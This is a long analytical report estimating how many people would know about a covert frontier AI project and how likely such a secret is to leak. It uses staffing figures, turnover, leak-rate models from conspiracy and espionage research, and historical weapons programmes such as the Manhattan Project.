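Known methods tend to save both labour and computing power, since a team that copies them skips the failed experiments. AI agents save labour but use computing power. At OpenAI, the median researcher by agent use consumed more than $600 of computing a day at the prices the company charges customers, and the top tenth consumed more than $7,000.

At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, $600 buys 300 chip-hours, the daily output of 12.5 chips, and $7,000 buys the daily output of about 146. OpenAI's prices presumably include a profit and other costs, so the true chip counts are probably lower. The table shows what these counts would mean for the two projects.

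| Use of agents per researcher | Repeat project, 20 researchers | Leading project, 600 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $600 a day | 250 chips | 7,500 chips |
| $7,000 a day | about 2,900 chips | 87,500 chips |

For comparison, DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, and the middle case for a leading project assumed 100,000. A small team that relied on agents as heavily as OpenAI's top users do could need more chips for its agents than for its training run.

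Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, passed its monthly spending on staff in April 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The comparison leaves out pay in shares, a large part of compensation at such companies, and customer prices overstate Anthropic's computing costs. Even so, internal use grew more than 250-fold between January and September.

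Agents also raise the demand for experiments. At OpenAI, experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, though the company notes that its computing power had also grown. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink. Lambert calls computing power the biggest bottleneck for post-training projects like Tülu 3, which used between 100 and 600 chips at once for four to five months.

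A hidden project short of chips may therefore not get the full saving in staff, so its estimate should use a value closer to 1 for the share of labour still needed with agents. With 1 instead of 0.7, the repeat project needs 29 person-years rather than 20.

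## Working out how many people would know

The workforce estimates came to 87 people for a repeat project and 1,325 for a leading one with agents as good as those of autumn 2026. The number of people who would know the secret is different, because it excludes staff who would never learn it and includes outsiders who would.

### Three grades of knowledge

Pozen (2010) points out in *Deep Secrecy* that government secrets differ in how many people know of them, what sorts of people know, how much they know and how soon they learn it. He calls a secret deep when a small group of similar officials hides even the fact that it is hiding something, and shallow when the public knows that officials are withholding a particular item. Every state secret lies somewhere between these extremes.

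A hidden project would be a deep secret to most outsiders and a much shallower one to the people working near it. For counting, three grades of knowledge are enough:

- Some people know the purpose. They know that the project is building a frontier model and that its backers are concealing it, so they are witting.
- Others know only that something is hidden. A guard could tell an investigator that a secret site exists, but not what it is for.
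- Others hold a fragment. An electrician who wired an unusually large computer hall may think nothing of it, but an investigator could combine that fact with others.

Only a witting person can reveal the whole secret in one conversation, but a headcount misses the fragments that exist outside people's memories. Scher notes that researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, which often leaves a paper trail, and that financial intelligence might detect chip rentals or hiring.

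People can also learn more than their jobs require. Martin and Mercer (2025) observe in *I'm Sorry Dave* that insiders, trusted people who betray that trust, typically gain more access than their role gives them. The pattern may not hold for ordinary staff, who do not go on to do harm, but it suggests that a count based only on job titles would be too low.

### What each group could infer

| Group | What the work shows them | Likely grade |
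|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | training code, test results, the model itself | purpose |
| Data-centre operators | type and number of chips; for some, the programs running on them | purpose, or something hidden |
| Administrative staff | budgets, contracts, names of recruits | purpose, or something hidden |
| Guards | the site, its visitors and its rules | something hidden |
| Annotators and outside experts | questions and answers for a model | fragment |
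| Suppliers' engineers | equipment delivered and its address | fragment |
| Construction workers | size of the building, its power and cooling | fragment |
| Officials and overseers | aim, cost and legal position | purpose |

Someone who writes training code would almost certainly know that the product is an AI model. They would not be witting if they believed that the work was legal and that inspectors knew about it. But Scher expects that an agreement would make certain kinds of AI research a crime and attach a strong stigma to them, so few people in the field would be unaware of the rules. It is safest to count nearly all the researchers as witting.

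It is harder to judge how many operators would know. A technician who replaces failed chips sees that the site runs AI hardware, but many legal sites run it too. The engineers who schedule the training run see much more. Annotators know that a model will learn from their answers, but they may not know who will own it.

### What compartmentation changes

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, is the most detailed account of how an AI laboratory could divide its knowledge. It draws on a workshop with 20 experts to define five levels of security for the methods behind AI models. It is about companies guarding against theft, so its results have to be adapted for a project that hides its own existence.

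They illustrate the levels with an invented researcher who prepares training data and needs to know how the company's training recipe responds to different data. Without any division of knowledge, a colleague posts the whole recipe in a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. At the second level, the head of the recipe team sends her a summary. At the fifth, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through administrators who handle messages but are not allowed to see technical content. Two researchers write the summary together, and a security officer reviews it.

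Far fewer people now read the recipe, but answering one question takes at least five people, including the researcher who asked it. She still knows that the company trains AI models. Dividing knowledge this way reduces the number of people who know a method much more than it reduces the number who know that the project exists.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a similar practice on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. He said the company shares each "compute multiplier", a design improvement that makes training more efficient, only with those who need to know about it, so very few people could leak all of these secrets, though more could leak one. He also guaranteed that a company of 1,000 people who all knew every secret would have a leaker and a spy. He was speaking off the cuff, and Anthropic then had about 150 staff.

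Suppose that 600 researchers work in ten separate groups of 60, and 12 of them oversee all the groups. Any of the 600 could reveal that the project exists, but only the 12 could reveal every method. An analyst would therefore start from 600 when estimating how likely the project is to be discovered, and from 12 when estimating how likely the methods are to leak.

Sella Nevo, a RAND researcher, told AI Frontiers that most work in a laboratory would not require direct access to the full model's weights, so the strictest rules would cover only small groups. People outside those groups would still know that the model existed.

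Compartmentation therefore keeps the secret mainly from support staff. Even this has limits, because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, laboratories must share many techniques with engineers and computer support staff before anyone can use them.

### What dividing knowledge costs

In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert advises model teams to avoid information silos because leaders need accurate reports from the people training the model about what is possible, and engineers need to talk to researchers to build tools for the next model. He thinks the system breaks down if senior managers demand results instead of listening to those reports. He also thinks a small team should sit in one room.

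He concedes that some silos are inevitable because the best employees hold so much know-how, and notes that at some companies the reasoning team is separate from the rest of post-training. But an estimate of how many people would know should assume that those who make the central decisions about a model know nearly everything about it.

OpenAI's restrictions on who could know about a project reportedly slowed development and made it harder for teams to work together. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), relaying a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources, describes a system called "tenting" that OpenAI used for its o1 model. Only people admitted to a project could see its code and data or discuss it. One source said that "you either had everything or nothing", and that the company later began giving people access to only the parts they needed.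 City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* gives much the same account and adds that the system separated even senior staff from one another, but it may rely on the same reporting.

Restrictions on sharing information between teams don't always prevent a team from working fast. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, described a company that split its internal messages into separate workspaces with layers of permissions, according to Gizmodo. His own team still launched Codex, OpenAI's coding product, in seven weeks, though he recalled working until 11 or midnight most nights. His account doesn't show how long the launch would have taken in a more open company.

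At RAND's fifth security level, nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive groups at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this rule particularly difficult for AI research because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The experts they consulted broadly agreed that the strictest measures were burdensome but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it.

None of these sources measures the slowdown. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists how secure-facility rules affect the speed of government projects among the questions that still need research. An estimate therefore has to start from an assumed figure and show what follows from it.

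Suppose dividing knowledge makes each researcher 20 per cent less productive. A project that needed 600 researchers would then need 600 ÷ 0.8, or 750, to finish on the same date. If the division kept a tenth of them from learning the project's purpose, 675 would know it, 75 more than if the project had told everyone everything. If the added researchers each contribute less than the others, the project would need even more of them or take longer, and a longer project has more turnover.

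### People who are not on the staff

An estimate should first add the candidates who turned the job down. Scher lists sting operations, in which investigators pose as recruiters for a covert project, among the ways to find researchers who are willing to join one. Some of the people a real project approached would refuse. Scher guesses that making frontier AI research illegal would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative, and it isn't an acceptance rate, but it suggests that refusals would be common. If half of those who heard the purpose turned the job down, filling 20 posts would leave 20 outsiders who knew the secret. Candidates who refused before hearing the purpose would know only part of the secret.

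Chip owners may be in a similar position. Even if an owner refuses a project's request to rent computing power, the owner learns at least that somebody wants a large number of chips.

Relatives usually notice that someone is hiding something, even if nobody tells them what it is. At Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, families lived on the site, and the rules barred staff from discussing their work at the dinner table. Scher suggests that intelligence services could interview people close to researchers. Some partners would learn a secret project's purpose despite the rules, but there is no good figure for how many.

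Background checks would add to the number of people who know something. AI Frontiers notes that American investigators may interview an applicant's friends, acquaintances and relatives. If they interviewed five people for each of 600 researchers, 3,000 outsiders would learn that someone they knew was applying for sensitive work. Each would have one piece of evidence, perhaps a weak one, since governments vet staff for many other jobs.

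The number of ministers, military commanders and budget officials who would know can't be estimated from the size of the workforce. A project of 20 researchers and one of 600 might both need approval from the same head of government. The larger project would probably also need money, electricity and buildings from several departments, each with its own officials and advisers. These people also change with elections and new postings, and those who leave would still know.

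### How turnover increases the total

If a project keeps a constant number of posts and fills every vacancy at once, the number of people it admits is:

people admitted = posts × (1 + yearly turnover × years)

A project that keeps a staff of 500 and replaces 15 per cent of them each year hires 75 people a year, or 375 over five years. In total, 875 people join the project, and 375 of them have left by the end. If it replaced people only on the last day of each year, the final 75 would arrive just as the project ended, and 800 would be a fairer figure.

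| Yearly turnover | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 525 | 550 | 625 | 750 |
| 12% | 560 | 620 | 800 | 1,100 |
| 15% | 575 | 650 | 875 | 1,250 |

The estimated rate for DeepSeek is 5 to 12 per cent, so 15 per cent is somewhat high for an organisation of that kind.

In the five-year example, the number of people who know the secret rises steadily from 500 to 875 and averages about 688. The average is the better figure to multiply by a yearly leak rate, because someone who leaves after one year can still talk during the other four. Using 500 would miss more than a quarter of the expected leaks.

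Growth makes the number of posts an even poorer guide to how many people would know. A project that grows steadily from 300 posts to 700 has 500 on average. At the same 15 per cent turnover, it admits 700 people to fill the posts and 375 to replace those who leave, or 1,075 in all.

RAND's fourth level includes compulsory holidays and job rotation, so that irregularities come to light while the usual person is away. Rotating staff within the project increases the number of people who have seen each part of the work, but not the number who know the project exists.

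### Witting numbers for the two projects

The estimates below use the earlier staff numbers for each project. The low, middle and high cases differ only in the number of researchers and, in proportion, administrative staff. For the leading project, the three cases are the three sizes in the earlier table.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers, repeat project | 10 | 20 | 40 |
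| Researchers and engineers, leading project | 300 | 600 | 1,020 |
| Witting share of researchers, repeat project | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Witting share of researchers, leading project | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Witting share of operators and administrative staff | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Witting share of annotators, guards and suppliers' engineers | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Witting share of construction workers | 0% | 0% | 0% |
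| Length of the repeat project, in years | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Length of the leading project, in years | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Yearly turnover | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Officials and overseers, including successors, repeat project | 5 | 15 | 40 |
| Officials and overseers, including successors, leading project | 20 | 60 | 200 |
| Candidates who learn the purpose and refuse, per 100 witting researchers admitted | 0 | 5 | 20 |
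| Relatives who learn the purpose, per 100 witting staff admitted | 5 | 10 | 25 |

Some evidence supports the staff numbers and turnover rates. The shares of people who would know about the project, and the numbers of officials, refusals and relatives, are judgements, and a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and recalculate the total.

| People who know the purpose | Repeat, low | Repeat, middle | Repeat, high | Leading, low | Leading, middle | Leading, high |
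|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 10 | 20 | 40 | 240 | 540 | 1,020 |
| Operators and administrative staff | 5 | 11 | 20 | 34 | 110 | 253 |
| Annotators, guards and suppliers' engineers | 0 | 4 | 20 | 0 | 45 | 225 |
| Replacements for witting staff who left | 1 | 4 | 24 | 27 | 209 | 1,124 |
| Officials and overseers | 5 | 15 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 200 |
| Candidates who refused | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 35 | 357 |
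| Relatives | 1 | 4 | 26 | 15 | 90 | 656 |
| Total | 22 | 59 | 180 | 336 | 1,089 | 3,835 |

As with the earlier workforce totals, the low total combines assumptions that all reduce the count, and the high total combines assumptions that all increase it. The high total for the leading project is about twice its workforce at any one time, mostly because of five years of heavy turnover.

In the middle case for the leading project, 695 of the 1,325 staff know the secret at any one time, but 1,089 people know it in total. Replacements, officials, refusals and relatives account for the other 394, which offsets much of the reduction from compartmentation. In the repeat project, officials are a quarter of those who know, so finding out how many ministries were involved would improve that estimate more than a better count of technicians.

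For the leading project, the number of people who would know depends most on the size of the research team. With every other assumption at its middle value, 625 people would know if the team had 300 researchers, and about 1,740 would know if it had 1,020. The next most important assumption is the share of annotators, guards and suppliers' engineers who would know, which moves the total between 1,025 and 1,346.

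These totals don't include extra staff to make up for work that compartmentation slows. If the leading project had to hire 750 researchers instead of 600, the middle total would rise from 1,089 to about 1,320.

Investigators can also learn from people who don't know the purpose. The next table sorts the staff employed at one time by grade, using the middle case and including 1,000 construction workers for the leading project.

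| Grade | Repeat project | Leading project |
|---|---|---|
| Know the purpose | 35 | 695 |
| Know only that something is hidden | 34 | 270 |
| Hold a fragment | 18 | 1,360 |
| Total | 87 | 2,325 |

The 1,360 is an upper limit on useful fragments, since most builders would know nothing that distinguished the site from an ordinary data centre. But it excludes builders who left before the peak. The repeat project uses an existing building, so the staff who hold only a fragment are its smallest group, and an investigator would have fewer than 90 people to find in each grade.

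## Estimating the chance that someone talks

In the middle cases, 59 people would know the secret of a repeat project and 1,089 would know that of a leading one. Estimating the chance of exposure from those numbers requires a formula, which is easy to derive, and a leak rate. The leak rate is much harder to estimate, and errors in it can change the result more than errors in the staff figures.

### The simplest model

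Let p be the leak rate, N the number of people who know and t the number of years. One person stays silent for a year with probability 1 − p, and for t years with probability (1 − p)^t. All N people stay silent for t years with probability (1 − p)^(Nt). The chance of at least one leak is the remainder:

chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt), or about 1 − e^(−pNt)

In the approximate version, e is the constant 2.718 (rounded) and pNt is the expected number of leaks. If 1,000 people know for five years and the leak rate is 0.0001 per person per year, the expected number is 0.5 and the chance of at least one leak is about 39 per cent. The chance is below 50 per cent because the expected number counts every leak, and some projects would have two or more.

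The formula depends on three assumptions:

- Independence: one person's decision to talk has no effect on anyone else's, and no single event pushes many people to talk at once.
- A constant rate: someone who has known for ten years is as likely to talk in the next year as someone who learned yesterday.
- Belief: the outside world believes any leak, so one is enough to end the secret.

The estimate doesn't require everyone to be equally reliable. If 999 people each have a leak rate of 0.00001 and one has a rate of 0.09, the expected number of leaks is about the same as for 1,000 people with a rate of 0.0001 each.

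The table gives the chance of at least one leak in five years.

| People who know | Leak rate 0.000004 | Leak rate 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 99% |

The formula multiplies the leak rate by the headcount, so a tenfold error in either has the same effect, but the leak rate is more uncertain. The witting headcounts for a leading project ranged from 336 to 3,835, a factor of 11. The two leak rates in the table differ by a factor of 25, and the evidence is consistent with a much wider gap.

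### Where the low rate comes from

The lower rate is from Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, a paper in the journal PLoS ONE. Grimes wanted to know whether large conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, could stay secret for long. His formula is slightly different from the simple one:

chance of exposure = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes uses φ, the chance that at least one of the N people leaks in a given year, as the expected number of leaks a year. The two are almost equal when leaks are rare, but only the expected number can exceed 1. For a Moon-landing hoax, Grimes counted all 411,000 people who worked for the American space agency NASA at its peak. His formula gives a 95 per cent chance of exposure after 3.7 years, while the simple formula gives it after 1.8. For a few thousand people at his leak rate, the two formulas give nearly identical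 results.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that had been exposed. He assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 per cent by the time each one came out, and solved for p. In the simple formula, this means dividing 0.69 by the number of people times the number of years.

| Case | People, by Grimes's count | Years | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013 | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0000041 |
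| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis until Peter Buxtun exposed it in 1972 | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0000042 |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI, the US federal police, which its scientist Frederic Whitehurst exposed | 500 | 6 | 0.00025 |

Grimes used the lowest of the three rates and large headcounts, such as the NSA's entire staff, to favour the conspirators. Even so, he found that at most about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with less than a 5 per cent chance of exposure, and at most about 500 for 25 years. With the FBI rate in his formula, the five-year limit would be about 42 people.

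### The error in the mathematics

Grimes also modelled groups that shrink as members die or leave. A reader posting on the journal's website as nmrqip (2016) pointed out, in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, that the results were impossible, because the chance that the secret had already been exposed rose for some years and then fell. Grimes had put a changing headcount into a formula that holds only for a constant one.

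Grimes's *Correction* (March 2016) replaces tφ with the sum of φ over the whole period, so each year is counted with that year's headcount. It did not change the original conclusions, because they assumed a constant headcount. A project with staff turnover needs the corrected version. For low leak rates, the sum is roughly p times the average number of people who know times the number of years.

*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper that uses the model, starts from the corrected formula and describes the process as memoryless, which is the same as assuming a constant rate.

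The other dispute on the journal's website was about the data. Martin Robbins objected that the paper had only three cases, with three leak rates, one of them more than 50 times the others, and that nobody could derive a general value from so few. Richard Tol thought the mathematics was textbook material and the observations too few to support any conclusion. Chris Bauch, the editor who handled the paper, replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest.

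Robbins and Tol have the stronger case if the aim is a single number. One exposure, however well documented, is weak evidence of the underlying leak rate, because the leak might have come unusually early or late. By Grimes's count, the NSA's staff had kept the PRISM secret for 180,000 person-years when Snowden revealed it. Under the simple model, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the leak rate runs from about 0.00000014 to 0.00002 per person per year, a nearly 150-fold range.

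### Who knew, and for how long

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, makes several objections, some of which raise the estimate and some of which lower it. Grimes took his cases only from secrets that came out, which makes the leak rate too high by an unknown amount.

Counting everyone at an institution makes the estimated leak rate too low if many of them didn't know the secret. Most NSA employees probably knew nothing of PRISM. Grimes notes that the FBI scandal over hair analysis involved 28 agents. He used the forensic department's full staff of 500 because Whitehurst had exposed wider problems. With 28 people instead, the leak rate would be about 0.004 per person per year, roughly 1,000 times the rate Grimes used for his predictions.

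The length of the secret is also disputed. The Tuskegee study began in 1932, but Grimes counted only from 1947, the point at which he judged that withholding penicillin made it unethical. Hagen argues that it was unethical from the start, because the doctors deceived the men about their disease, so the secret lasted 40 years. Using 40 years lowers the leak rate only from 0.0000042 to 0.0000026. Hagen also regards the case as proof that several thousand people can keep a secret for four decades, but it is weak evidence, since the doctors published their results in medical journals throughout.

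Hagen also reports an objection from the philosopher M Dentith, who points out that the three people who exposed these secrets, Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst, were not conspirators but had discovered wrongdoing by others. Hagen answers that they at least worked for the institutions concerned. If this pattern is common, the people most likely to leak a hidden project include some its managers never meant to tell, and a count of the staff who were told may leave them out.

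### Spies among people with security clearances

US records allow a separate estimate. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the Defense Department's personnel security research centre, describes 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offenses. Of these, 67 began in 1990 or later, and 37 of the 67 held a security clearance when they started.

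The rate also requires the number of people who had clearances. FAS's *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*, from the Federation of American Scientists, gives 4.9 million for October 2012. The *Fiscal Year 2017 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* gives 4.0 million for October 2017, and ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), from the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, gives 4.2 million two years later. Official totals go back only to about 2010, so the average for 1990 to 2015 is a guess. With 4.5 million people over 26 years, the calculation is:

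37 ÷ (4,500,000 × 26) ≈ 0.0000003 a year

That is about a thirteenth of Grimes's lowest figure. But only 2.9 million of the 4.2 million people with clearances in 2019 had access to classified information. Using 2.9 million for the whole period would raise the rate to 0.0000005.

The 1980s were worse, as 50 people with clearances began to spy in that decade. If 4.5 million people were cleared then too, the rate would be about 0.000001 per person per year. FAS thinks the number of cleared people may have been higher at some points in the Cold War.

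These rates count only the spies whom investigators identified. Herbig has no doubt that others exist, and some take decades to come to light. If investigators found one in ten, the rate since 1990 would be about 0.000003, close to Grimes's low figure. But the one in ten is invented, so the agreement means little. The rates also undercount leaks to journalists, because prosecutors rarely treated them as espionage before 2009, and an official who talks to a reporter anonymously may never face a charge.

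This rate is too high for a single secret, partly because it counts people who betrayed any secret, not one in particular. It also includes people who were caught before they had passed anything on, about a quarter of the offenders since 1990.

The more serious difficulty is that most cleared people guard ordinary military and diplomatic secrets and accept their government's right to have them, whereas staff on a hidden AI project would be helping to break an international agreement. The cleared population is therefore better evidence for a lower limit on the chance that a staff member talks than for a typical value.

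### Shared causes

Leaks may come in clusters. Suppose nine out of ten hidden projects have contented staff and a leak rate of 0.00001 per person. In the tenth, a grievance such as a concealed accident or a hated director raises everyone's rate to 0.00091. The average rate over the ten projects is still 0.0001, but the chance that a given project has a leak differs from what it would be if all ten had that rate.

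| People who know, for five years | Every project at 0.0001 | One project in ten with a shared grievance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 45% |

When a shared cause such as a grievance drives leaks, the chance of at least one leak is lower than if people leaked independently at the same average rate. This is because the expected leaks are concentrated in projects with the grievance. The effect is small for 100 people and large for 10,000, so an analyst who assumes independence will be too confident that a large project will leak. An outsider who learned of the grievance would have good reason to expect a leak even from a moderate-sized project, since 1,000 people at the higher rate have a 99 per cent chance of at least one leak in five years.

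People also recruit one another. Among the offenders Herbig studied who began spying after 1989, 27 had a recruiter, who in 11 cases was a friend or relative. Marta Rita Velazquez, a Cuban agent, befriended Ana Belen Montes while both were students in Washington and recruited her in the 1980s. Montes became the top analyst on Cuba at the Defense Intelligence Agency. The formula would treat the two women's spying as unrelated events.

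### Recruitment by foreign services

A foreign intelligence service recruited 16 of the 27. Such services choose their targets, so the leak rate depends partly on how hard a rival is looking. A government that suspected a hidden project would presumably approach the project's staff, their relatives and people who had recently left. The leak rate would then rise, contrary to the assumption that it stays constant.

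Background checks on recruits deal with only part of the problem because, according to Martin and Mercer, most known insiders turned against their organisation after joining it. They also say that insiders directed by a capable outside power, such as a hostile state, can do the most harm.

People without access of their own can also become spies. Herbig lists 62 offenders who had no clearance when they began. Ten of them relied on their memory of classified information, and another 21 worked with an accomplice who still had access. Gwendolyn Myers never had a clearance, but she and her husband, a State Department analyst, spied for Cuba for about 30 years. She transcribed his notes and passed papers to Cuban agents by swapping shopping carts in a supermarket.

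### Punishment, reward and conscience

According to *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, the philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" when a member would lose little and gain a lot by revealing it. The paper gives the example of Edward Snowden, who had a lot to lose, since the United States had punished Chelsea Manning for leaking government secrets, but even more to gain. His gains can't have been mainly financial, so a person's gains and losses have to include how they feel about keeping silent.

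Herbig's figures on motive suggest that payments to informants would sway some people but not most. Money was a motive for 28 per cent of offenders who began in 1990 or later, down from 45 per cent in the 1980s, and 68 per cent of the recent group received no payment. Divided loyalties were the second most common motive, at 22 per cent. But these offenders broke the law to help a foreign state or to inform the public, and a legal reward from an international body might attract a different and larger group.

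The threat of punishment presumably lowers the leak rate, but there is no good measure of how much. Punishing someone who complains could also create a grievance that others share. Grimes considered an extreme case, in which a conspiracy quickly gets rid of its members, and expected the resulting panic to make those who remained more likely to talk.

Moral objection seems to matter more in the exposed cases than in the espionage data. Buxtun and Whitehurst both raised their concerns with superiors first, and Whitehurst wrote his superiors several hundred letters between 1992 and 1997. A hidden AI project might provoke similar objections, particularly if the public came to see such work as dangerous. The people with the strongest objections would have refused to join, so those who refused may be more likely to talk than those who accepted. The refusals in the witting count therefore matter.

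### Leaks that change nothing

Several people had tried to reveal the NSA's mass surveillance before Snowden did. Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the agency access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also spoke out. Hagen thinks Snowden succeeded where they failed because he had proof. Buxtun also made several attempts before the Tuskegee story broke, and a group of Black professionals sent an editorial on the study to two leading newspapers without result.

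The formula can allow for this with one more number, q, the chance that the outside world believes a given leak and acts on it:

chance of exposure = 1 − e^(−pqNt)

The cases of Klein, Drake, Binney and Snowden give a q of one in four. For 1,000 people, five years and a leak rate of 0.0001, that would lower the chance of exposure from 39 to 12 per cent. But four people in one affair are weak evidence, and none of them was revealing a breach of a treaty that other governments had the means to investigate. Applying q to Grimes's leak rates would also be wrong, because he measured the time until the public accepted the story, so his figures already account for failed attempts.

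### Telling the public and telling a rival

Someone who knows about a hidden project can inform the public, for instance through a journalist, or privately inform another government. Herbig's data suggest that the private route is more common, at least among cases that reach the courts. The data include 77 attempts to pass on information since 1990, counting each recipient separately. Of these, 62 were to recipients in foreign countries, mostly in Asia, the Middle East or Latin America, seven were to the American public, and the rest were to Al Qaeda or unknown recipients.

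Suppose that the total leak rate is 0.0001 per person per year, and that one leak in ten goes to the public and the other nine to a rival government. Over five years, a secret held by 1,000 people would have about a 5 per cent chance of reaching the public and about a 36 per cent chance of reaching a rival. The public's share of leaks is probably higher than the court cases suggest, for the same reason that the espionage data miss most leaks to the press.

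A foreign government can act on an informant's story without persuading anyone else, and it can compare the story with satellite pictures or chip purchases, so q is probably higher for a rival than for the public. But a rival may say nothing for years, to protect its source or because it finds the information useful. Montes reported to Cuba for 17 years before her arrest in 2001. Investigators learned of Velazquez from Montes in 2002, and the American public heard about her only in 2013.

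A public leak about a hidden project could bring demands for an inspection within days. If a rival learns of the project privately, it might instead start a hidden project of its own, and the agreement could fail without anyone announcing a breach.

### The chance for the two projects

The last calculation combines a leak rate with the average number of people who know the secret. If the number who know rises steadily, the average is about 57 over one year for the middle repeat project and about 970 over three years for the middle leading project. Multiplying the average by the project's length in years gives person-years of knowledge.

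The table uses three leak rates. The lowest, 0.000004, is Grimes's. The central rate, 0.0001, is a judgement. It is well above the rate for cleared Americans, because the work would be illegal and rivals would be looking for it, but below Grimes's FBI figure. The highest, 0.001, allows for the possibility that far fewer people knew the FBI secret than Grimes assumed.

| Case | Person-years of knowledge | Leak rate 0.000004 | Leak rate 0.0001 | Leak rate 0.001 |
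|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat project, middle | 57 | 0.02% | 0.6% | 6% |
| Repeat project, high | 330 | 0.1% | 3% | 28% |
| Leading project, middle | 2,900 | 1% | 25% | 95% |
| Leading project, high | 15,300 | 6% | 78% | nearly 100% |

These are the chances that someone who knows the project's purpose tells an outsider. They include quiet leaks to a rival but not discovery by other means, such as an inspector finding the chips. For a small repeat project, a leak is unlikely except at the highest leak rate. For a leading project, the chance in the middle case ranges from 1 to 95 per cent, depending on the leak rate.

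People also have to keep the secret after the work ends. If the 59 people who knew about the middle repeat project had to stay silent for another ten years, the chance of a leak at the central rate would rise from 0.6 per cent to about 6 per cent. For the middle leading project, ten more years would raise it from 25 per cent to about 75 per cent.

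## Checking against past secret programmes

The estimated chance of a leak from the middle leading project ran from 1 to 95 per cent, depending on the leak rate. Past secret programmes can show which part of that range is more realistic. The table covers six government weapons programmes, with years counted from the date in the first column. A rival here means a government the programme's backers wanted to hide it from, so the Soviet Union counts as a rival of the Manhattan Project despite being a wartime ally.

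| Programme and start | People employed | People who knew the purpose | Years until a rival learned | Years until the public learned | Exposure by people | Exposure by sites, purchases, images or publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942 | about 129,000 at the peak | perhaps 1,000 to 5,000 | 0 | 3, by announcement | Soviet agents in Britain and at Los Alamos | missing research papers |
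| Soviet biological weapons, 1973 | up to about 60,000 | unknown, probably thousands | 7 for strong suspicion, 16 for detail | 7 for suspicion, 19 for admission | two senior defectors | anthrax outbreak, satellite images |
| South Africa's nuclear weapons, 1974 | about 1,000 in all, a few hundred at once | unknown, probably hundreds | 3 | 3 for suspicion, 19 for admission | possibly a spy in the navy | satellite images of a test site |
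| Iraq's secret uranium enrichment, 1982 | several thousand to 20,000 | unknown | 9 | 9 | an engineer who defected | purchases abroad, inspectors' searches |
| Iran's Natanz site, about 2000 | unknown | unknown | 2 or less | 2 | an exile group's sources | satellite images |
| Syria's reactor, 2001 | unknown | unknown | 6 | 6 to 7 | photographs from an official's computer | satellite images |

Only the Manhattan Project's headcount comes from employment records. The Soviet, South African and Iraqi figures are estimates by former participants and outside analysts, and the numbers of people who knew each programme's purpose are rougher still.

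### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project's peak headcount leaves out most of the people who worked on it. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, took his figures from a once-secret personnel history. Contractors employed 125,310 people at the peak in June 1944 (the total of nearly 129,000 for that month seems to include military staff). They made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, and Wellerstein estimates that around 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by the end of the war, nearly four times the peak. Some of them may have been hired twice.

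Staff turnover at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was 6.6 per cent a month, so the plants had to refill nearly 80 per cent of their posts each year. The estimates for a hidden AI project assumed 5 to 15 per cent. Turnover among Oak Ridge's construction workers was 17 per cent a month. If a hidden data centre had 1,000 construction posts for a year and lost workers at that rate, about 3,000 builders would work on it. The number of people who knew a fragment of the secret would rise from 1,360 to about 3,400.

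Most of the people who left could not have revealed much. In Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?*, the historian Alexandra Levy says officials deliberately kept the project's purpose from most of the workforce. The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* also says that very few people knew it. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, construction workers and junior engineers usually had low-level clearance and a red or blue badge, while the leading scientists wore white badges and generally knew that the goal was an atomic bomb. *Life* magazine estimated in 1945 that a few dozen men knew the project's full meaning and perhaps 1,000 others knew it involved atoms.

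That estimate is probably too low, since Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, employed up to a couple of thousand people, and some scientists at other sites also knew. If 1,000 to 5,000 people knew, they were 1 to 4 per cent of the peak workforce. In the middle case for a leading AI project, 30 per cent of the staff would know, even with the builders included. The difference is plausible because the Manhattan Project needed tens of thousands of plant operators who watched dials without knowing what the plant made. An AI project has no equivalent, so Los Alamos alone is a closer comparison.

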